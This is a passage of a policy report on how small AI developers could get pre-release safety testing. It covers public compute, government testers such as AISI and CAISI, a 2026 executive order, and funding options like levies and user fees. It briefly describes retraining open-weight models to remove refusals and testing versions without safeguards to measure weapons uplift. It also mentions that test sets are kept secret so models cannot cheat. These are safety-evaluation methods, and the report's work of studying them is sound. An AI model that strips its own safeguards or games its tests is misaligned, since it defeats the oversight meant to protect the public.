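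National Compute sells its capacity, so a private developer could presumably buy some without waiting for a review panel or promising to publish results. This may be what a developer needs if it has money but can't find chips. The company also promised $100 million in free computing credits, but these are for the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI for scientific research. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the mission in October 2026. Companies are evidently willing to donate compute on a large scale, though for federal science and not for other developers' safety tests.

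Government agencies use a related service, Grid Defense, to test AI models before deciding whether they are safe enough to use. Each agency sets its own tests and keeps the details secret, partly so that models can't learn to cheat. An AI agent called Marshall runs the tests and sends anonymised results to researchers. The agencies also see the results, and the laboratories then decide for themselves whether to release their models.

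Grid Defense serves people with government, military or university email addresses, so a developer cannot book a test of its own model. It also depends on each agency having specialists who know what to test for.

### How many tests NAIRR could support

A rough calculation can show whether public compute is large enough for a testing pool. Suppose that NAIRR has the equivalent of 5,000 H100s and reserves 5 percent of them for safety tests. A 30-day month has 720 hours, and the chips might do useful work for 80 percent of that time, with the rest lost to faults and setting up. The monthly supply is then:

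> 5,000 × 0.05 × 720 × 0.8 = 144,000 chip-hours

Suppose a developer wants to test an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips, and in practice 16, because servers usually hold eight. The tests are the same as in the thirty-person firm's bill: 170 tasks, six attempts at each, and 2 million tokens per attempt, for three versions of the model. If 16 chips can process 20 million tokens an hour, each version takes 102 hours, and all three use 4,896 chip-hours.

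Retraining the model to make the two altered copies takes much more compute. Common methods for changing all of a model's parameters use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so this model needs at least 200 H100s. Using 240 chips for 72 hours per copy takes 34,560 chip-hours. With the other 4,896 chip-hours of work, a complete campaign, meaning one full set of tests on one model, needs 39,456 chip-hours, worth about $99,000 at $2.50 an hour.

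A method that uses less compute leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. If this takes 32 chips for 72 hours per copy, the campaign needs only 9,504 chip-hours. The next table shows how many campaigns a 5 percent reserve could support each month, using both figures for NAIRR's size.

| Retraining method | 5,000 chips (250 reserved) | 1,360 chips (68 reserved) |
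|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 3 | None, because 68 chips cannot hold the model during training |
| Small added set | About 15 | About 4 |

The processing speed and training times are guesses. If the model ran at half the assumed speed, the reserve of 250 chips would still support three campaigns with full retraining, but only ten with the method that needs less compute. The choice of method matters more than these guesses. The lower-compute method is probably enough to remove refusals, as the Llama 2 project at CAIS suggests, but it is less certain to show how much biology a determined group could teach the model.

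Three campaigns a month would probably be enough for models of this size, since few developers publish them. Smaller models need much less, and the thirty-person firm's own tests would use only about 7,000 chip-hours. Donations could also cover a good part of the demand. In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million H100 hours, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Partners With Voltage Park to Support NAIRR Pilot*. That would be enough for 25 campaigns with full retraining.

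But long research tasks could quickly use up the reserve. Six runs on each of 20 tasks at METR's spending limit could take 480,000 chip-hours if all the money went on chips, which is more than the entire reserve would supply in three months. Any reserve would also leave less compute for scientists, and Nagar and Eaves already consider NAIRR too small for American universities.

### Where research compute falls short

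NAIRR probably has enough chips for a modest testing service, at least on the higher estimate, but its rules suit research projects better than product releases. Timing is the most obvious problem. If a firm applied to NAIRR on the first day of a 33-day training run like Arcee's and waited the full three months for an answer, its model would be finished about two months before it heard back. Applying earlier is difficult because NAIRR tells applicants to submit only when they are ready to use the machines immediately. The quicker start-up route might be fast enough for a small model, but its cap on compute would probably rule out a full testing campaign on a large one.

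A standing reserve of chips would solve most of this. NAIRR could approve developers in advance and let them draw on it when a model is ready. The chips would sometimes be idle, which is hard to justify to researchers who are waiting for compute time. NAIRR could reduce the waste by lending idle chips for research that can stop at short notice.

The duty to publish is harder to reconcile with safety testing. Other researchers can learn from an open report, but a detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could also help an attacker. The pool would also have to replace any test questions that a developer published. Publishing total scores and keeping the questions and answers private would be a reasonable compromise, but NAIRR and EuroHPC would have to agree that this counts as sharing results.

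A small developer that applies to NAIRR could reveal information about an unreleased model to its largest competitors. The committee that matches projects to machines includes representatives of every organisation that provides resources, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from private partners, but they then lose access to the donated chips. They would also need to know that the university running the machine can protect an unreleased model from theft.

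Many of the available chips are old. NAIRR's list includes 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. In an example application in Michael and Middelkoop's slides, the applicant requests newer chips because the older ones cannot run a common technique for speeding up language models. Researchers can still test small models on old chips, but a trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over many of them and would run slowly.

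NSF does not expect to catch up with industry on computing power. Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the agency, said in January 2026 that it would be "priced out" of the highest level of computing and would aim for the level below, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. That level may be enough for testing, but the gap with industry will matter more as test tasks get longer.

The lack of testing staff is the most serious weakness. NAIRR and the hubs employ people who help users run software on large machines, not people who know how to judge a plan for growing a virus. NAIRR's selection rules make the shortage worse, because reviewers consider whether applicants have experience relevant to the proposed work. A firm that needs help because it has no biosecurity expert could be refused free compute for lacking one.

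A university laboratory could solve both problems by applying on the firm's behalf. It would qualify more easily than a company, and it might already employ a suitable specialist. It would also be more independent than the firm's own staff. But academics need results they can publish, and few would want to repeat the same tests every time a company released a new model.

### Whether open-weight models avoid these problems

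Supporters of public compute can reply that these objections apply mainly to closed models, whose developers want to keep the weights secret permanently. An open-weight publisher plans to give the weights away, so it would lose little if someone stole them from a university computer two weeks before the release. It also has less reason to object to publishing test results, and it can hand over a complete copy of the model for testing. With no fixed launch date, it can wait for a compute allocation.

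Much of this is right, and it makes open-weight models the best candidates for testing on public compute. But the argument about theft doesn't hold if the tests show that the model is unsafe to release. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer should keep the weights private, and a stolen copy would do the harm that the tests were meant to prevent. The tester therefore has to protect the weights as if the model were dangerous until the results show otherwise.

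Waiting can also hurt developers of open-weight models. Their models compete with others that anyone can download for free, and a rival may publish a better one during a three-month wait. Some developers would skip the tests to avoid the delay, particularly if no law required testing. A standing reserve would therefore still be valuable for open-weight models, although a delay of a few weeks would hurt their developers less than it would hurt a company with a fixed launch date.

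Once the weights are public, independent researchers can test the model without asking the developer. This fits NAIRR's rules well, since its examples of suitable projects include benchmarking existing models. Such tests come too late to stop the release, but they can warn users, help companies that adapt the model, and show what to look for in the next version.

Publishing the weights does nothing about the shortage of testing staff, and NAIRR's reviewers would still look for relevant expertise in the thirty-person firm's application.

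## Using government testers as a backstop

Government testers employ the kind of specialist that NAIRR lacks. If a government tester agreed to test the thirty-person firm's model, the firm wouldn't need its own virologist or a grant of compute. But the American and British testers have spent most of their time on models from the richest developers, and the public services that accept any developer don't yet test for dangerous abilities.

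### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British institute worked in its first year, which began in November 2023. Its automated tests, like those Reflection AI ran for Beam, used question sets and longer tasks that required software tools. In expert red teaming, specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model. Human studies compared people who used the model with people who had only older tools, such as internet search.

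Red teaming and human studies take so much expert time that AISI planned to save them for the most worrying models. Every model would first go through automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results showed a worrying rise in ability, testers would spend another one to two weeks on tailored prompts and some red teaming. A very large rise would lead to full red teaming and perhaps a human study, which can take several weeks. AISI described this plan as an ideal it had not yet reached. It also thought the science was too young for any tester to certify a model as safe.

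A model that needed every kind of test could therefore be with AISI for more than a month. An open-weight publisher could probably wait that long, especially if the tests were free.

AISI is well funded for a government tester. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, so AISI receives roughly $80 million. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading models. In its first year, it chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. A model trained on Arcee's budget would probably have been a low priority.

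### CAISI's agreements with five leading developers

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 the department renamed it and directed it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the two earlier ones.

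These agreements let CAISI test models both before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified premises, which matters because a good question about weapons may itself contain secrets.

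Even a leading laboratory would struggle to buy access to government experts and secret knowledge.

CAISI's 2025 instructions call for voluntary agreements with private developers and don't exclude smaller companies, so the thirty-person firm could ask for one. But CAISI might have no spare capacity. Its forty evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 average about two a month. If CAISI had $10 million a year throughout and spent all of it on testing, each evaluation cost at most about $440,000. That is not far above the $341,640 in the firm's bill, and CAISI also has to pay for its work on standards and guidance.

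### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up another route for government testing, led mainly by security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the process with other agencies.

The agencies start by building a classified benchmark to measure a model's cyber abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting White House and other security officials.

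If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days run only until the release to partners, so the general public may wait longer.

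An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is enough for AISI's automated tests and some red teaming but leaves little time for a human study. The order rules out a compulsory licence, although a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a test.

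The main problem for the thirty-person firm is that the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it could not show whether the firm's model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets. The report adds that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly.

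The agencies may have chosen a narrow definition. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the process as applying to certain models whose code the developer keeps private. If both accounts are right, the thirty-person firm's model would not qualify, because it is cheap to use and anyone can download it.

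### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The firm can't check these accounts because the government has not published its rules. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details. Neither the government nor the companies have to reveal test results, or even who took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

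Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms of a related programme that collects information about software flaws.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Most of the other records are emails telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model, so the government was already using at least that part of the process.

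The government argued that releasing the records could damage national security. It also claimed that the partners' names were confidential business information, because they came from developers' customer lists, and that internal advice to the president was protected. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

Like any tester, the government has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, and an enemy could also learn from them which weaknesses worry American agencies. Semafor's columnist adds that the process may be most useful for giving the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to hide. But these reasons don't justify hiding the terms of entry, such as which developers may apply, how long a review takes, and who will handle the model's weights. An attacker would gain little from knowing these terms, and a small developer needs them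 to plan a release around a government test.

### White House control over CAISI

The order also weakened CAISI. Soon after Trump signed it, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down the May announcement of its new agreements, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was among the companies that urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

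By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

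On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. CAISI had no permanent director. The White House had dismissed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that CAISI would gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Greater influence is plausible, since a tester that senior officials ignore can't do much about a dangerous model. But the critics' fear has some support, because CAISI had already stopped publishing assessments on instructions from the officials taking control of it. Some officials also believed that the April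 dismissal of a former Anthropic researcher resulted from the administration's feud with that company.

A small developer that used government testers would be handing over an unreleased model to people who answer to politicians, and those politicians may favour one of its competitors. Its customers would also trust a good result less if they suspected officials had influenced it.

CAISI still publishes some guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using a model. The guidance could help a firm that has to design its own novice trial, but it gives the public no findings about particular models.

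Some critics thought CAISI lacked independence even before the White House stepped in. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI is too close to industry because it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's main contact in government. Hatheway prefers a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and charities. Such a network could serve small developers well, but someone would have to build it, and companies hire most of the people with the right skills.

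### Research centres as assessors

A quicker way to add independent testers would be to use organisations that already do secret technical work for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, recommends federally funded research and development centres. Outside organisations run these centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

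Liu objects to the executive order mainly because the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would choose research centres as outside assessors, but government agencies would still make the final decision. The United States already vets cloud services for federal use in a similar way.

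The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the relevant agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI developers. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the department.

The proposal would protect better against pressure from industry than from the White House. The Department of Defense would choose the assessors and already pays them, so a centre that displeased it could lose later work. Still, a written assessment from another organisation would make it harder for officials to change a result unnoticed. The research centres could also help small developers if the government paid them to take on more models, but Liu's proposal addresses the accuracy of the existing process and would not widen access to it.

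### NIST's open testing platform

In July 2026, a different part of NIST launched a service with much looser entry rules. AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on data that NIST keeps private, which prevents developers from training on the answers. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement can submit a model that works with the platform's software. In its road map for the service, NIST (2026) promises to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

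The thirty-person firm could therefore apply, but the three initial tests would not answer its question because none measures whether a model could help someone cause harm. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes tests in which models interpret images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), human genome data and public safety events. The first phase will also accept only a "very limited number" of models.

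AITE's design could still suit a shared testing pool. Outside organisations can contribute secret data and a task, and NIST then runs many models on them. A biosecurity group could supply questions about dangerous viruses, and small developers could have their models tested on the questions without seeing them. NIST eventually wants hundreds of automated tests, which resembles the first stage of AISI's plan.

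NIST would have to improve security before it added questions about weapons. According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST protects models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive but unclassified material. That may be enough for ordinary company data, but not for questions that draw on classified knowledge. NIST also publishes every result under the developer's name, which could discourage a careful firm from testing whether its unreleased model is dangerous.

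### The Scale AI arrangement

An earlier American scheme was closer to what the thirty-person firm needs. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first third party to evaluate models on its behalf. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had been with large companies, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

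The institute and Scale AI would design the tests together, and Scale would run them for developers of any size. A developer could test its model once and decide whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale argued that governments would otherwise need to build their own expensive testing facilities and would probably still fail to meet demand.

This division of work makes sense for a pool because a contractor can run one set of government tests for many companies. But the subjects Scale named were mathematics, reasoning and coding, not weapons. Developers could also keep their results private, so one could receive an alarming score and tell nobody.

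Scale promised more details within weeks, but the scheme seems to have faded. No results from a small developer appear to have followed, and NIST's May 2026 announcement of CAISI's agreements does not mention it. Four months after the launch, Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale. A small developer that used Scale now would be giving an unreleased model to a tester part-owned by a competitor.

### Help for smaller developers in Europe and Singapore

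The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more likely to exempt a small company that can't find an outside evaluator than to provide one. The code expects developers of the most capable models to have them tested by independent outside evaluators. Small and medium-sized companies that sign the code can contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources but doesn't have to. A company that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

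Most small developers would not reach this part of the code anyway. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Arcee's Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 17 trillion tokens:

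> 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

That is about one-eighth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would need some reason to suspect the model was dangerous before anyone had tested it.

The AI Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. A sandbox can help a startup understand its legal duties, but the regulator running it may have no biosecurity experts. The EU's testing and experimentation facilities have specialist staff and equipment, but they serve particular industries, such as health care, farming and manufacturing. The Act's separate testing support structures advise public authorities, not developers.

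Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox connects companies that use AI with specialist testers. It deals mainly with finished applications, such as a hospital's system for summarising medical records, so it could be useful to a company adapting someone else's model for customers. The thirty-person firm could not rely on it for a weapons test, because testers who can check medical summaries may know nothing about growing viruses.

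### Why governments concentrate on leading developers

Governments have sensible reasons to start with the leading laboratories. New abilities usually appear in their models first, and AISI wrote that these systems give it the best view of how AI is developing. Testing these models gives officials time to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. Officials' secret knowledge about weapons also helps most when a model may be capable enough for that knowledge to matter. CAISI's job also includes tracking how American AI compares with that of rival countries.

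Smaller developers can benefit from this work. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a test designed for a leading laboratory's model could be ready by the time a small developer needs it. This helps only if the government lets the small developer use the test.

General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger. A small company could train an ordinary model heavily on biology and make it more useful for creating a virus than a stronger general model. AISI acknowledged that its way of choosing models could miss risky systems.

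According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the leading laboratories have promised in a voluntary agreement with Trump to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. These auditors can't fully replace CAISI, because they won't have the government's secret knowledge and the companies will choose them. But they could take over some of the routine work, leaving CAISI more time for developers that have no auditor.

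A public tester could serve those developers on a modest budget by following AISI's plan of starting with cheap tests. Suppose 30 smaller developers each submit one model a year. For each model, two specialists spend two weeks on automated tests at $150 an hour each, which costs $24,000. The chips for running and retraining three versions cost another $17,640, as in the thirty-person firm's bill. If six models cause concern, only those six go through the remaining tests.

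| Approach | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests for all 30 models | 30 × $341,640 | $10.2 million |
| Automated tests for all 30 | 30 × $41,640 | $1.2 million |
| Remaining tests for 6 | 6 × $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Automated tests first, then full tests for 6 | | $3.0 million |

Full tests for everyone would use up CAISI's budget, while starting with automated tests would take less than a third of it. The share of models that cause concern is a guess, and each additional one would add $300,000 to the cost. Sharing test tasks among the developers would lower the total.

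The saving is worthwhile only if the cheap tests rarely miss a dangerous model, and AISI did not know how often that would happen. A public tester could find out by also running the full tests on a few randomly chosen low-scoring models. Checking three a year would add $900,000 and bring the total to about $3.9 million, roughly 5 percent of what the United Kingdom spends on AISI.

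## Deciding who pays and who picks the testers

A public body might spend about $3.9 million a year testing models from 30 smaller developers. The funding could come from general taxation, a levy on large developers, fees charged to users, or computing credits that cloud companies donate. Each source puts the cost on a different group and gives that group a different kind of influence over the testers.

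| Source of money | Who bears the cost | In a lean year | Influence of the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | The legislature cuts the budget | Officials can redirect the testers or stop them publishing |
| Levy on large developers | The companies, and partly their customers and investors | Income falls with the companies' spending | Small if the law fixes the rate, large if companies can stop paying |
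| User fees | The developer whose model needs a test | Too few customers pay for the permanent staff | Customers can move to a more lenient tester |
| Donated credits | The donors | Donors keep their chips for paying customers | Donors decide what to give, and may learn about rivals' models |

### Taxes and donated credits

Taxpayers have a good reason to pay for safety tests. If a test keeps a dangerous model off the internet, the people the model might have harmed benefit most, while the developer loses a product.

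But a tax-funded pool has to compete for money every year, and California's CalCompute has already failed to get funding once. When federal money is short, building new research facilities can squeeze the budget for operating existing ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. A testing pool could easily end up with a new computing cluster and too few virologists. A tax-funded pool also risks political control. White House officials, for example, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

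Donated credits cost the public nothing, and they cost the donor little if the chips would otherwise sit idle. But the supply is unreliable, because donors have fewer idle chips when demand is high, which is also when small developers have the most trouble renting them. Credits also cover only compute, which is about 5 percent of the thirty-person firm's bill. They would be most useful for occasional large jobs, such as retraining a trillion-parameter model.

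### Fees at the national laboratories

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has a well-tested way of sharing expensive public equipment, such as powerful X-ray sources and supercomputers, with outside researchers on standard terms. Under the DOE Office of Science's definition, these user facilities are open to people of any nationality or employer, and reviewers allocate time by the merit of the proposed work. Users pay no fee if they intend to publish their results, and the full cost if they want to keep them private. A facility must not compete with a service that private companies already offer.

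Argonne National Laboratory's *Differences between non-proprietary and proprietary research* describes the terms for using the laboratory, which is near Chicago. Users who publish their results get free machine time and can work with Argonne's researchers, but may have to pay for materials. Users who keep their results private get only limited help from staff. Both groups must tell the laboratory enough about an experiment for it to be done safely. Private users keep the rights to their data, with a few exceptions, according to the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*.

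The thirty-person firm would probably have to pay under these rules even if it promised to publish. Argonne's terms for free access exclude experiments aimed at a specific commercial result, such as a product for sale, and almost every test before a release concerns a product. A testing pool would have to drop that condition to give such firms free access.

The pool would also have to change what the full fee buys. If a company pays to study a new battery material in private, outsiders lose little by not seeing the results. But a developer that pays for private testing could conceal a danger, such as a model's ability to help make a virus. The pool could protect the trade secrets of developers that pay in full, but always keep a copy of the results and report serious dangers to a regulator.

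The DOE can also charge small users slightly less. The U.S. Code allows it to add an administrative charge of up to 3 percent of the full cost, and to waive that charge for small businesses, universities and nonprofits. The waiver would save the thirty-person firm about $10,000 on its bill of $341,640.

### Wind tunnels for industry

Government wind tunnels are a closer precedent, because companies use them to test new products before anyone's life depends on those products. Under the Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949, the United States built tunnels that private companies needed. The current text in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code authorises up to $136 million for tunnels that "shall be available primarily to industry" for testing experimental aircraft and missiles. NASA staffs and operates the tunnels. It must schedule tests to suit industry's needs but divide the time according to the public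 interest, with an emphasis on military requirements.

Until 2008, federal regulations also set out how companies paid. Under *14 CFR Ch. V* (2008), a company first had to explain why it needed a NASA wind tunnel. It then paid all direct and indirect costs, including electricity and the time it took to install and remove the model. NASA gave the company one set of final results to keep. A company that cancelled with less than 60 days' notice had to pay for the time the tunnel stood idle, up to the cost of its booking. A testing pool could use a similar rule, because an AI developer whose model is late can leave specialists with nothing to do.

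NASA (2008) then removed these regulations and left charges and priorities to its own manuals. NASA's *Test Planning Guide for High Speed Wind Tunnels* (2021), which covers the tunnels at its Ames centre in California, makes results public unless the customer pays a fee to keep them private or a government sponsor classifies them. Companies pay before the test starts. The first legal agreement usually takes about four months, longer than a NAIRR application, but a company can sign a general agreement once and then add each new test in one to two months. This kind of agreement would suit a testing pool that approves developers in advance.

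NASA's tunnels also show how facilities with few customers can close when fees have to cover all their costs. In Kidwell (2003), *NASA Ames Research Center Update on the Wind Tunnel Closures*, the official then in charge of the Ames tunnels told staff that public money had kept the tunnels running until the mid-1990s, and customers had paid only for tests whose results they wanted to keep private. After Ames lost that money, every customer had to pay. The Unitary tunnels had steady business and managed well. Two others, including one large enough for full-size aircraft, had few customers, and lost more of them when NASA ended its helicopter research programme. Income from the Unitary tunnels covered the other two tunnels' costs for several months, but in May 2003 Ames began to close those two.

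The following year, RAND's *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* found that about a third of NASA's 31 main test facilities were underused. It warned that charging users the full cost put these facilities at risk of "financial collapse". Yet RAND considered 29 of the 31 important to keep. They cost about $130 million a year to run, less than 1 percent of NASA's budget, and RAND recommended shared financial support for those most at risk.

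Dividing a pool's fixed costs among its users can discourage developers from testing. Suppose a testing pool spends $3 million a year on permanent staff and premises and divides this equally among its users. Thirty users would pay $100,000 each. If only ten developers had models ready the next year, each would pay $300,000, and some would skip the test. The National Academies expected similar behaviour from aircraft companies when they reviewed plans for new wind tunnels. They thought use would depend strongly on price, and that fees would rise sharply if they included construction costs.

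Congress has since limited what NASA can charge. Under *Title 51* of the U.S. Code, NASA's fees must be competitive with those of other test facilities, and it must notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it tries to recover a facility's full costs. The U.S. Code (2019) also requires NASA to keep an account large enough to maintain its facilities "during periods of low utilization".

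Another rule in Title 51 lets agencies charge private users of space facilities only for direct costs, meaning costs the government would not otherwise have. If a testing pool already had its specialists, tasks and premises, the direct cost of testing the thirty-person firm's model would be about $17,640 for chips and $10,000 for the novice trial. The firm would pay $27,640, about 8 percent of the full bill, and someone else would have to pay for the permanent staff.

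### The AI Assessment Fund

The largest developers could provide that permanent funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit. Leading companies would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the companies together and provide the initial money.

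The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. To show why, Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

Testers may have conflicts of interest even when the company they are testing doesn't pay them. They may own shares in a former employer or hope to work for the company whose model they are testing. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund set qualifications for testers, assign them to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The fund would also need to negotiate enough time and access for them.

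Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The arithmetic is correct:

> 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
>
> 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The spending figures seem to cover everything the companies build, but the proposed levy applies only to general-purpose AI. The actual contributions would be smaller unless the levy covered all capital spending.

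Companies have since greatly raised their spending. The next table applies the same rate to the forecasts that three of them gave investors early in 2026.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $100 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $175–185 billion | $87.5–92.5 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $57.5–67.5 million |
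| Total | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million |

These totals also include other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses and satellites. If only half the spending counted as general-purpose AI, the three companies would still pay about $125 million a year.

The full fund of roughly $250 million would be about three times AISI's budget and 25 times CAISI's. It could pay for more than 700 sets of tests a year at the thirty-person firm's price. Tests of leading models cost more, but the fund could pay for about 70 a year at ten times that price. Testing the 30 smaller developers would cost less than 0.001 percent of the three companies' capital spending.

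A rate of 0.05 percent is probably higher than a new pool needs. At 0.02 percent, the three companies would pay about $100 million, which is more than the United Kingdom spends on AISI, and the pool would run short of specialists before it ran short of money. But the cost of human comparison runs could rise tenfold in a year if tasks keep getting longer, so the pool should be able to raise its rate later.

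Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so many of the chips they use appear in cloud companies' accounts. Amazon could pay a large contribution for data centres that Anthropic uses, while Anthropic paid little. A levy on each developer's spending on compute, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

The fund would also have to prepare for a fall in spending. If investors lost confidence in AI and the three companies halved their building plans, the fund's income would halve too, but the companies' existing models would still need tests. The fund could base contributions on average spending over several years, or save part of its income in good years.

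Voluntary contributions would be riskier. In the example above, Amazon provides about 40 percent of the money, so the fund would find it hard to ignore a threat from Amazon to leave. A levy set by law would remove that threat, although the companies could still lobby legislators to lower the rate.

### The AI Safety Fund

The closest existing equivalent is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. This is about 4 percent of what the three companies would pay in one year at Koivula and Tlaie's rate.

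The AI Safety Fund gives research grants and does not test its members' models before release. It has completed two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 organisations received a total of more than $5 million in the second round. More than 100 had applied. The grants covered subjects such as cybersecurity, the monitoring of AI agents, and automated testing for biological risks.

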